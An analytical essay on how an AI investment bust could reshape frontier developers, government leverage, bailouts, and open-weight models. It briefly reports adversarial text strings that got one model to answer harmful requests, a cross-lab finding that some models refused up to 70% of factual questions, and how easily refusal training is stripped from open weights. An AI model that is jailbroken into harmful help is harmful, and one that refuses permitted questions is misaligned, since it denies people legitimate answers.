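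Consolidation would also make large failures more likely. Suppose each developer has a 10% chance in a given year of a serious flaw that affects all its customers. With four developers of equal size and independent flaws, the chance that at least half of all customers are affected in the same year is about 5%. With two, it is 19%. The average number of affected customers doesn't change, but fewer of them have a working alternative.

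In July 2024, a faulty update from one security company, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including those of airlines and hospitals. A fault in one AI model could cause similarly widespread failures if many companies relied on it to write code or approve payments.

Different developers' models don't always share the same weaknesses. In 2023, Zou and colleagues found strings of text that could make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer harmful requests about 88% of the time, but Anthropic's Claude 2 only about 2% of the time. Still, models make many of the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The most accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Losing a developer would therefore reduce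 protection against shared failures by less than the example that assumes independent failures implies.

Rivals also check one another's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models and published what they found. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests, and OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in some tests of factual accuracy. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report that July, researchers at both companies publicly criticized the decision. xAI published a report in August. Governments and independent testers could do some of this work, but few have as much compute or experience as a competing developer.

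Employees who object to a company's decisions also need somewhere else to go. After leaving OpenAI, Leike joined Anthropic and continued similar research. If only two or three developers remained, a researcher who left one might find that the others had the same policies or weren't hiring. In a bust, managers would be most tempted to cut the work these employees cared about, and would have less reason to worry about losing them.

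## Who would gain bargaining power, AI companies or governments?

Governments would probably have more bargaining power early in a bust, when AI companies needed money, and could lose it later if fewer suppliers remained. Their advantage over a company in serious trouble might last only a year or two, and they would have little over one as rich as Google. A government that wanted lasting influence would have to write it into contracts or laws while the companies still needed help.

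### What each side can do without a deal

Bargaining power depends largely on what each side can do if talks fail. Suppose a developer spends $100 million a year to run a government service on its model, and a rival's model is nearly as good, so the government would pay the developer at most $150 million a year. If they settle on the midpoint, the price is $125 million.

Then a bust leaves the developer short of cash. Losing the contract would frighten its lenders and cost it another $60 million, so it would now accept as little as $40 million. If the rival later closes, the government would have a much worse alternative and would pay up to $400 million.

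| | Least the developer would accept | Most the government would pay | Price halfway between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bust | $100 million | $150 million | $125 million |
| Developer short of cash, rival still in business | $40 million | $150 million | $95 million |
| Developer short of cash, rival gone | $40 million | $400 million | $220 million |
| Developer recovered, rival gone | $100 million | $400 million | $250 million |

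The same reasoning applies to other terms, such as how long the government can test a model before release. The even split is only an assumption, since a side that can more easily wait usually gets a larger share.

The government would probably have the most bargaining power over AI companies when they run short of cash, which normally happens before they close. OpenAI would probably run short first. Anthropic's savings could last until 2029 or 2030, and some of its rivals might be gone by then.

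A bust also makes government loans and steady contracts more valuable to a company that nobody else will fund, but it makes permission to build another data center less valuable when the existing ones are half empty.

### Asking for a rescue

In November 2025, long before the share prices of AI companies fell, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said the company wanted banks, private investors and a federal "backstop" or "guarantee" to help pay for its infrastructure, according to Newsio (2025). Under a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't. On a $100 billion loan, a guarantee that cut the interest rate from 9% to 5% would save OpenAI $4 billion a year. If OpenAI defaulted and its lenders recovered only $40 billion, taxpayers would owe them the other $60 billion.

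Friar withdrew the remark the same day, writing that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point," as Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reported. The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, ruled out a federal bailout. He said that the country had at least five major frontier companies and that "if one fails, others will take its place." Officials also told reporters that the government had no plans to consider a backstop, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (2025).

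Sacks's argument depends on alternatives being available. It was a good argument in 2025, but it gets weaker with every developer that fails. If a bust left two or three American frontier developers, a government that used their models for defense and public services would find it much harder to let another fail.

Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, argues that technology companies have no equivalent of a bank that is "too big to fail." That is mostly right for customers, who can switch models far more easily than an economy can replace its banks. The argument is weaker for creditors, because OpenAI's suppliers have borrowed heavily in reliance on its contracts. The government might let OpenAI fail and then face pressure to help Oracle or the data centers' lenders.

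Opposition to a rescue comes from both left and right. The Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, published Sherer's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires* (2026), which urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for a bailout. Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) asks Democrats to reject public funding under any circumstances. On the right, Horowitz's *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* (2026) warns of a taxpayer-backed rescue in 2027.

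Governments have a good reason to rule out rescues early, because lenders who expect one will charge too little interest and lend too much, which makes a bust more likely. But such promises are hard to keep. In September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers fail, and a day later it agreed to lend the insurer AIG $85 billion. An absolute refusal would also give up the government's chance to demand something in return for a rescue, such as the stake of nearly 80% it took in AIG.

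Some critics think a less visible bailout has already begun. *The AI Bailout begins with BAAJA* (Raskin, 2026) objects to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, a bill that would remove some of the environmental rules requiring public input on data centers and other projects. *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout* (Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, 2026) describes the bill as part of a wider effort to protect the industry from economic reality. "Bailout" seems too strong a word for faster permits, which can't pay a company's debts. But the bill matters for bargaining because companies want permits most while compute is scarce, so Congress would be giving away a concession when it could get the most for it.

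### Aid in return for ownership

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, an American chipmaker that had lost almost $19 billion the year before. The price was $8.9 billion, but nearly two-thirds of that was grants the government had already awarded to Intel and not yet paid. The rest came from a program to make secure chips for the military. Intel therefore gave up shares for money it had expected to receive without giving up any ownership.

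Intel's weakness helps explain why it agreed. It needed cash and customers, and two weeks earlier Trump had publicly called on its chief executive to resign. Yet the government got little formal control. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters.

The stake seems to have been a very good investment. Trump said it had made the government about $60 billion (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). If that is right, the shares were worth almost eight times what they had cost, which would tempt any government to take another stake.

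Discussion of public stakes in AI companies began during the boom. In June 2026 Trump called public ownership a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). Stan (2026) reported in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* that Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a 50% public stake, but that no legal mechanism existed for either idea.

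A month later, OpenAI was in early talks about giving the government a 5% stake, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). OpenAI could still raise money from investors then, so it probably wanted political goodwill more than cash. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) mentions growing scrutiny in Washington over the misuse of advanced models and who would benefit from the industry's huge valuations. In the autumn, Trump ruled out nationalizing the frontier developers but said he "might" take stakes in them. Anthropic and the administration both denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

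A bust would make a stake in an AI company much cheaper. If the government invested $50 billion in OpenAI at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion, it would own about 4%. If the valuation had fallen by 80%, the same money would buy about 17%, and OpenAI would struggle to refuse conditions on safety testing or future sales.

Ownership can also weaken a government's will to regulate. At the November valuation, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $62 billion. A new rule that reduced OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost a government with that stake over $6 billion on paper. The government would also have a reason to favor OpenAI over developers in which it owned nothing, which could concentrate the industry further.

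### Choosing the buyer of Global Crossing

A government can also influence a failed company by deciding who may buy it. Global Crossing, the undersea cable company, went bankrupt in January 2002. That August, Hutchison Telecommunications of Hong Kong and ST Telemedia of Singapore agreed to pay $250 million for 61.5% of the reorganized company, according to the telecom news site Converge Digest. Creditors would get the other 38.5%, along with $300 million in cash and $200 million in new debt. The bankruptcy court approved the plan in December, but the buyers still needed the government's permission.

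The Defense Department resisted the sale. Global Crossing's network carried some of the U.S. government's communications, and officials worried about Hutchison's alleged ties to the Chinese government. Converge Digest reported that IDT, an American telecom company, made a rival bid in February 2003 and argued that the Asian buyers were a security problem. Global Crossing hired Richard Perle, the chairman of a Pentagon advisory board, to help overcome the department's resistance.

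Hutchison offered to fill four of the ten board seats with American citizens whom the government had approved, according to the law firm WilmerHale (2003). On April 28, the committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks announced a 45-day investigation anyway. Hutchison withdrew two days later, and ST Telemedia took over its half of the purchase.

WilmerHale thought ST Telemedia presented no real security issues. Even so, the company, which ultimately belonged to the government of Singapore, had to sign a long agreement with the FBI and the Departments of Justice, Defense and Homeland Security. The text that the FCC published includes these terms:

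- Half of the directors whom ST Telemedia nominated had to be independent American citizens with security clearances, and the government could reject them.
- The company had to keep its domestic network, and control of it, inside the United States.
- Domestic communications had to pass through an American facility where the authorities could carry out lawful surveillance.
- A security director had to approve most purchases of network equipment.
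- If the company broke the agreement, the government could ask the FCC to revoke its licenses or try to bar it from federal contracts.

Surveillance was a main purpose of the agreement, according to a Washington Post investigation that Fierce Network later summarized. The foreign investment committee approved the purchase in September (Converge Digest, *Global Crossing Receives Govt. Approval for Sale to ST Telemedia*, 2003). ST Telemedia (2003) announced the FCC's approval on October 8, almost ten months after the court's decision.

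The government shaped Global Crossing's board, network and choice of owner without investing in the company. It could do so because the company needed licenses, the buyers were foreign, and every month of delay hurt the sellers more than the government. The terms stayed in force after the company recovered, so a government can keep influence it gained while a company was weak.

The US government would have less control over a domestic sale. If Microsoft bought a failed AI developer, the foreign investment committee would have no role, and developers don't need FCC licenses to sell their models. Officials would have to rely on merger law or on the buyer's wish to keep its government contracts. Security reviews can also reduce competition. A frontier developer would cost far more than Global Crossing did, so if the government turned away foreign investors, the remaining bidders might all be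 hyperscalers.

### Cryptography research and military use

The cryptography dispute of December 2026 shows how the US government deals with a few leading developers when none of them is short of money. Anthropic and OpenAI were each testing unreleased models when their researchers found flaws in some of the mathematics behind internet encryption. In a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, the companies said they had promptly told the government. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

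VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the government asked the companies to pause this research, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. Google had also reported progress, though less. Officials at the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, reportedly feared that China could steal the work. The companies didn't mention a pause in their statement. They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened security, but argued that slowing legitimate research wouldn't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. On December 8, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency disputed accounts of a pause request.

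The companies and the NSA each had something the other needed. The companies knew what their models had found and could decide how much compute to spend on finding more. The NSA could judge how dangerous the findings were and warn the public with more authority than the companies could. VandeHei also reports that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government has more power over releases than any published rule suggests, but outsiders can't tell how it uses that power or whether it treats every company alike.

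A pause would have cost the companies little, because cryptography research brings in almost no revenue. Cooperation here is therefore weak evidence that a government could persuade them to delay a profitable model. A developer close to running out of cash might resist such a delay more strongly, unless the government offered compensation.

A conflict over military use earlier in 2026 was much more hostile. The Defense Department had given Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and it wanted to use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In February the department threatened to use emergency powers to force the company to comply, or to label it a "supply chain risk," which could stop military contractors from using its models in their work for the department.

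Anthropic still refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, giving some of them up to six months to switch, and the department said it would apply the label. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department, which it said contained similar limits. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, although an appeals court in Washington later declined to suspend a related order. Relations had improved by late September, when Trump had dinner with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

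Both sides could sustain this fight because both had alternatives. The contract's full $200 million equaled about four days of Anthropic's revenue at the time, so it gave the government little leverage. The label was a bigger threat because it could affect Anthropic's other customers. The government could turn to three other suppliers. If Anthropic had been the only frontier developer left, an order to stop using it would have hurt the military much more. If Anthropic had been close to bankruptcy, it might have given in before a judge could hear the case.

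### Are fewer companies easier to regulate?

Governments can monitor a few AI companies more easily than many. Officials can meet three chief executives in an afternoon, as the quiet talks over cryptography suggest, and inspectors can spend more time on each company. Having fewer companies also makes it easier to stop one careless developer from undercutting the rest.

But a regulator with fewer companies to compare learns less about each one. Suppose a developer says a new safety test would delay its models by six months. If a rival already runs the same test in three weeks, officials know the claim is exaggerated. If there is no rival, they have to take the developer's word or build the expertise to check it themselves.

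Concentrated industries may also lobby more easily. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in 1965. Suppose a proposed rule would cost an industry $1 billion, and a campaign costing $150 million would defeat it. If the industry had ten equal companies, each would lose $100 million from the rule, so none would pay for the campaign alone, and each would prefer the others to pay. If it had four equal companies, each would lose $250 million, so any one of them would come out ahead even if it paid for the whole campaign.

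Research partly supports this argument. In a study of lobbying on trade policy, Bombardini and Trebbi found that companies in more concentrated industries tended to lobby individually, while those in more competitive industries worked through trade associations. Cowgill, Prat and Valletti found that American companies' lobbying spending rose after mergers. But Grier, Munger and Roberts found that campaign contributions rose with an industry's concentration only up to a point and then fell. These findings don't prove that concentrated industries win more often, since a company may spend heavily because it is losing.

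AI companies also lobby against one another. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped fund a political group that opposes strict state regulation of AI, and in February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. If a bust removed one side, lawmakers would no longer hear from a well-informed opponent of the other. This seems more dangerous than a rise in total lobbying spending, which might even fall if the surviving companies had to save money.

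On balance, consolidation would make it easier for governments to supervise AI companies on matters where the companies were willing to cooperate, but harder to overrule them when they refused. American railroads are a discouraging example because the government gained effective control of their rates only after a few groups had taken over most of the network.

### Governments without a frontier developer

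Most governments' power over an American developer comes mainly from their markets, since they couldn't offer a rescue large enough to matter and would have no say in who bought the company. The European Union can set conditions because few companies would want to lose its customers, especially in a slump. A small country has less influence because a developer that dislikes its rules can leave without losing much. Some governments could gain bargaining power by agreeing on common terms and buying together.

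India has many customers but no frontier developer. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, a paper for the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research center, Goswami (2026) advises the government to use its own purchasing to protect itself against consolidation. Government AI contracts should, in Goswami's view, involve several suppliers and require *data portability*, which lets a customer move its data to another supplier in a usable form. Goswami also wants India to help set international AI standards, and to spend public computing money on running models instead of competing with the largest companies to train them.

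Portability strengthens a customer's bargaining position by lowering the cost of switching. Suppose an agency pays $10 million a year for an AI service, and moving to an equally good competitor would cost $6 million. Its supplier could raise the price by almost $6 million for one year before the agency would save money by leaving. If the agency kept its documents, instructions and test results in a form that other models could use, switching might cost $1 million, and the supplier could raise the price by only about that much.

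Using several suppliers has costs. An agency has to test every model, train its staff on more than one system and perhaps give up a bulk discount. The protection can fail if the suppliers rent compute from the same cloud company, or if one buys another. The agency would do better to give its second supplier some real work every month than to keep an unused contract for emergencies.

The best time to ask for these terms is before a bust or early in one, while suppliers are competing for steady customers. The agency should also receive regular copies of its data. A promise to hand over the data later is much less useful if the supplier goes bankrupt, because the supplier may reject the contract and the engineers who could export the data may have left.

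## What would happen to open-weight models?

A correction would probably leave fewer companies training new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Models already released would remain available. Cloud companies would have more reason to fund open models because they would need uses for idle chips. Chinese startups, which built most of the best open models of 2026, would find it harder to pay for the next generation.

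### Who pays for open models?

A company that gives away a model has to benefit in some other way, and cloud companies can do so by selling the computing power to run it. Suppose a customer spends $100 a month on a closed model, of which $60 goes to its developer and $40 to the cloud company that runs it. If the customer switches to a free model and uses it twice as much, the cloud company gets $80 and the customer saves $20.

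Amazon released Ergo, its first open-weight model developed in-house, on December 1, 2026. Amazon (2026) says customers want to run models on their own hardware and adapt them with their own data. But Amazon also sells Ergo through its cloud. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that a faster version running on Amazon's own Trainium chips produces 2,200 tokens a second, compared with just over 400 for the standard one.

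A glut would strengthen this motive, because idle chips earn nothing. Amazon would have less cash to spend, but training a model costs little compared with building data centers. Amazon's ties to other AI companies are a bigger complication. It owns shares in Anthropic and has agreed to invest in OpenAI, and a good free model takes business from both.

Nvidia has a similar reason to support open models, since anyone who runs one needs chips. It makes its own open models, called Nemotron, and in 2025 it led a $2 billion investment in Reflection, an American startup that announced its first open model, Beam, in October 2026. A bust would cut Nvidia's profits but also make it keener to find customers other than the hyperscalers.

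Meta has no cloud business that could gain from open models, and its policy on releasing them has changed several times. It gave away its earlier Llama models, then kept the first Muse Spark closed in April 2026. In October it released the weights of a later version with extra safety training (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). It is keeping its stronger model, Muse Wonder, to itself (Kitson, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, 2026). Lambert, in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026), thinks the open model is a retrained Muse Spark 1.2, although Meta already had version 1.3. The open model's license requires companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to make a separate agreement with Meta. A correction would probably weaken Meta's commitment to open models, because free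 models would be an easy cost to cut.

Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek use open weights to win foreign users and a reputation for keeping up with the frontier. That reputation is crucial to raising money, according to *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects. These developers are already trying to earn more from their models. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October but didn't publish the weights until November 4, so customers had to pay for access until then. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, the first increase in an open model's list price, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). The e-commerce and cloud company Alibaba can fund its Qwen models from its other profits, but it has kept some of the largest closed. In a correction, startups that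 depend on investors would benefit less from having a large audience and would need paying customers more urgently.

Governments and nonprofits are less interested in sales. A Swiss public consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Mozilla also describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. A bust would not remove their reasons for building models, and governments would have another reason if fewer suppliers remained. But tax revenue and donations usually fall in a slump, so funding might be short when there was the most reason to spend it.

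### How far behind are they?

According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best public closed models, and the best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind. The calculation uses an index of benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo scored 323, and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

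The size of the gap depends on when it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights, and it grew by a day each day afterward because no better open model appeared. Closed developers may also have reached these scores in private before they released anything.

In October, open models were six to seven months behind closed models in cybersecurity, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* for Epoch AI. The best open model then was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were not out yet. In December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi matched a closed model from June in simulated attacks on computer networks. That puts the gap at about five months when Kimi's weights came out. The newer model explains only part of the difference between the two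 estimates.

How far open-weight models trail the frontier depends on the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in understanding photographs of furniture assembly, while Epoch AI found an average gap of four months on its general index between January and May 2026. The gap can also be wider on long tasks than on short ones. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2 four months behind on tests of particular skills and almost seven months behind on long simulated attacks.

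Developers can also prepare for public tests, and the answers sometimes leak into training data. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones. In Amazon's results, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on coding tasks that Amazon had kept private. Amazon sells Claude and competes with Kimi, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the result fits the wider pattern. A business with unusual work should probably expect a gap of more than three months.

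### What a slowdown would do to the gap

Suppose open developers start three months behind and each group normally advances at a steady pace. The table shows where they would stand a year later. The third column gives the gap in ability, in months of progress at the 2026 pace. The last column uses Raschka's method, which counts the time since a closed model first reached the open model's level.

| Closed developers | Open developers | Difference in ability | Raschka's measure |
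|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pace | Normal pace | 3 months | 3 months |
| Half pace | Normal pace | None after six months | None after six months |
| Half pace | Half pace | 3 months | 6 months |
| Normal pace | No new models | 15 months | 15 months |
| Half pace | No new models | 9 months | 15 months |

If open developers stopped, Raschka's measure would reach 15 months no matter how slowly closed models improved, so a longer gap in months after a bust would not prove that open models had become less competitive.

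Open developers would also struggle to close the gap completely. They learn partly from closed models, including by *distillation* (training a model on another model's answers), so they would have less to copy as they caught up. Closed developers can learn from the people who use their coding tools every day, which Interconnects describes as a clear advantage now that so much training involves practicing real tasks.

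Funding is the bigger uncertainty. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to run into difficulty before closed ones, perhaps by the end of 2026, and their models to show the effect three to nine months later. Because of this delay, good open models released early in a bust would be weak evidence that their developers were financially secure, since the money for those models would already have been spent. If investors pulled back from everyone, open developers would probably slow down more than Google or Anthropic, and after a year their models would be three to nine months behind.

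Losing one developer might not matter much to open-weight models, because others have taken the lead before. Meta led open models in mid-2024 and DeepSeek matched OpenAI's GPT-4o that December, by SemiAnalysis's comparison, and Moonshot leads now. But those changes happened when money was plentiful, and a correction could hurt several developers at once.

Open models might even help cause a correction. The Fierce Network opinion article *America's AI bubble consolation prize* argues that investors in closed models were counting on intelligence staying scarce and that open weights have ended the scarcity. So far customers have not acted as if it had ended, since Anthropic's revenue kept growing while good open models were available for much less. The argument would be stronger if customers stopped finding the newest closed models worth the extra money.

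### How long would the existing models be useful?

Model weights don't wear out, so a company that used Kimi K3.1 Pro to sort invoices in 2026 could still use it for that in 2029, perhaps on chips it had bought cheaply after a bust. Some models can even run without a data center. Meta's open model, which has 816 billion parameters, fits on two Apple desktop computers with a combined terabyte of memory.

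An open model that had already been released would limit what a surviving closed developer could charge for sorting invoices. But the old model wouldn't know about later tax rules unless someone gave it the documents or trained it further, and people would keep finding new ways to trick it. It would be a poor substitute in software engineering, where customers pay for the best available model. Interconnects observes that closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, while open ones are left catching up. If nobody trained new open models, the old ones would protect customers from price increases on a shrinking share of the work.

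### Would a bust favor China?

*How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, describes how a bust could make Chinese AI systems the standard in much of the world. In its scenario, models stop improving much and investors lose faith. American companies raise their prices and concentrate on wealthy customers and defense contracts. Chinese companies, which have state as well as private money, sell cheap open models to developing countries and build them into infrastructure, so switching becomes expensive.

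Models did not stop improving in 2026, but the rest of the argument doesn't require them to have stopped. Investors could also lose faith because costs had grown faster than revenue.

Chatham House's argument is weaker on the finances of Chinese developers, for which it gives no figures. Z.ai's prospectus for its January 2026 stock market listing in Hong Kong showed a loss of about 2.4 billion yuan ($330 million) in the first half of 2025, on revenue of about 190 million yuan. The listing raised around $560 million. Some of the loss was non-cash, and Z.ai has grown since then, but a company with losses this large relative to its revenue needs investors as much as OpenAI does. Alibaba is much safer, so a bust would not affect all Chinese developers equally.

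Developers of popular open-weight models do not necessarily earn money from their use. Seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in August were open models built in China, according to Mozilla. But an American hosting company can download one and charge for running it, and the developer may receive nothing unless the license requires a share.

The Chinese government could keep a few developers in business, and their models would be cheap to support by the standards of national industrial policy. Chips might be harder to provide than money. Chatham House suggests that Washington could respond to a bust with new export controls, but American chip companies that had lost customers at home would press hard for permission to sell to China. It is hard to predict which side would win.

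Poorer countries would also have American models to choose from. Lambert estimates that the gap between the best American and Chinese open models roughly halved in October, and finds that Western models attract far more users than Chinese ones of similar size and quality. A country can fairly easily replace an open model that it runs on its own servers, but it would depend more on a Chinese supplier that also owned its data centers and telecom network. Chatham House's case is therefore plausible for cheap AI in developing countries, but much weaker as a prediction that China would take the technical lead.

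### Mozilla: a nonprofit takes over a browser

Netscape, whose web browser was losing to Microsoft's Internet Explorer, published the browser's source code in 1998. AOL bought Netscape the next year and kept paying programmers to work on the public code, under the name Mozilla. In May 2003 AOL settled a lawsuit against Microsoft for $750 million and seven years' free use of Internet Explorer, so it had little need for a browser of its own. That July it cut the Netscape team and helped set up the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation, giving it $2 million, equipment and the Mozilla trademarks.

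The Mozilla Foundation released Firefox in November 2004, when Internet Explorer had about 90% of the market. Firefox had close to a third by 2010. Google paid to be the browser's main search engine, and those payments provided about 85% of Mozilla's $67 million revenue in 2006. The dot-com crash had weakened AOL, but its settlement with Microsoft was the more direct reason it withdrew.

Mozilla could start with a small gift from AOL because the code was already public, the programmers knew it well, and improving a browser mainly required their time. An AI nonprofit could start with public weights too, but it would have to buy a great deal of computing to produce a better model. AOL's gift would be worth about $3.6 million today, which would rent fewer than 200 H100 chips for a year at March 2026 prices, while OpenAI uses the equivalent of well over a million H100s.

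AOL was also solvent, so it could give away what it no longer wanted. A bankrupt AI developer usually could not, because its creditors would expect the court to sell the weights. The closest equivalent to what AOL did would be for a rich company such as Meta to stop developing frontier models, publish its last one and pay some of the staff to maintain it. A nonprofit maintaining the model would still need a regular income, and like Mozilla, it might have to depend on a competitor for it.

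### National LambdaRail: universities use the spare fiber

National LambdaRail came out of the telecom glut. In 2003 a group of American universities and regional research networks began acquiring long-term rights to dark fiber from Level 3 and other carriers. They added optical equipment and built a research network of about 12,000 miles. Members typically pledged $5 million each over five years. The network could carry many separate connections on the same fiber, so researchers could move huge datasets or experiment with new network designs without disrupting other users.

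Cheap fiber made National LambdaRail possible, but so did members with steady budgets and engineers who could run a network. The fiber outlasted the network. National LambdaRail competed with another university network, Internet2, and attempts to merge the two failed. In 2011 the billionaire Patrick Soon-Shiong promised $100 million for an upgrade and took control, but the network closed in 2014.

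Universities could rent idle AI chips together in the same way. Twenty members paying $1 million a year each could rent about 2,900 H100s at a glut price of 80 cents an hour. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train Kimi K2.5, a leading open model of January 2026. At 40% of the chips' maximum speed, the universities could repeat that training in about two months. They would need nearly two years to repeat the training of OpenAI's GPT-5, which used 6.6 × 10²⁵ calculations by a rough estimate. Neither figure includes failed experiments, data or staff.

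A shared research cluster is a realistic public benefit of an AI bust, and it could produce useful open models, though not frontier ones. Its members would have to set it up while rents were low and replace the chips within several years. National LambdaRail had trouble paying for upgrades even though its fiber would have lasted for decades.

### Permanent access and permanent risk

Open weights limit concentration because nobody can withdraw them. If only two American frontier developers remained and one cut off a customer, the customer could switch to an open model. Researchers could also study an open model's internal workings without asking its owner.

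The same permanence creates a safety problem. A closed developer that discovers misuse can block requests, ban users or withdraw the model. AISI points out that an open-weight developer loses these options for good when it publishes the weights. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute, because people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

Some open models refuse very little. GLM-5.2 declined none of the dangerous cybersecurity and biology tasks in an evaluation by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) also found weak safeguards in GLM-5.2's successor. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but acknowledge that the model can also help defenders.

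AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. If a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw and companies need five months to fix their systems, a seven-month gap is long enough but a three-month gap isn't. A slowdown at the frontier could shorten that time by letting open developers catch up, but companies would also have fewer new threats to prepare for.

Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, argues that people have exaggerated the danger. More than a month after Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights, there was little public evidence of the severe harm that some had predicted. Lambert expects open models to speed up existing cybercrime without causing a catastrophe, but admits feeling nervous about that view after a wave of serious software flaws in October. A few months of experience can't rule out a rare disaster, and evidence about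 hacking is of little use for judging the risk from biological weapons.

An open-weight developer short of money might also skimp on safety training, especially since it may never find out who misused a copy of its model. If it went bankrupt, the copies would keep circulating with nobody responsible for warning users about newly discovered faults.

Developers can reduce the risk by testing models before publishing their weights and holding back the most dangerous models. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for safety reasons. According to a researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), this was apparently the first time a Chinese developer had publicly given that explanation. A delay also lets a developer sell access before anyone else can run the model, so a company short of cash might welcome one. A delay improves safety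 only if testers and software companies use the time.

Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects argues that a ban probably couldn't work, because another country could train and publish similar models and Americans would download them. After a bust, the surviving closed developers would still have a commercial reason to want a ban, so governments would need testers who don't sell models to provide evidence about the risks.
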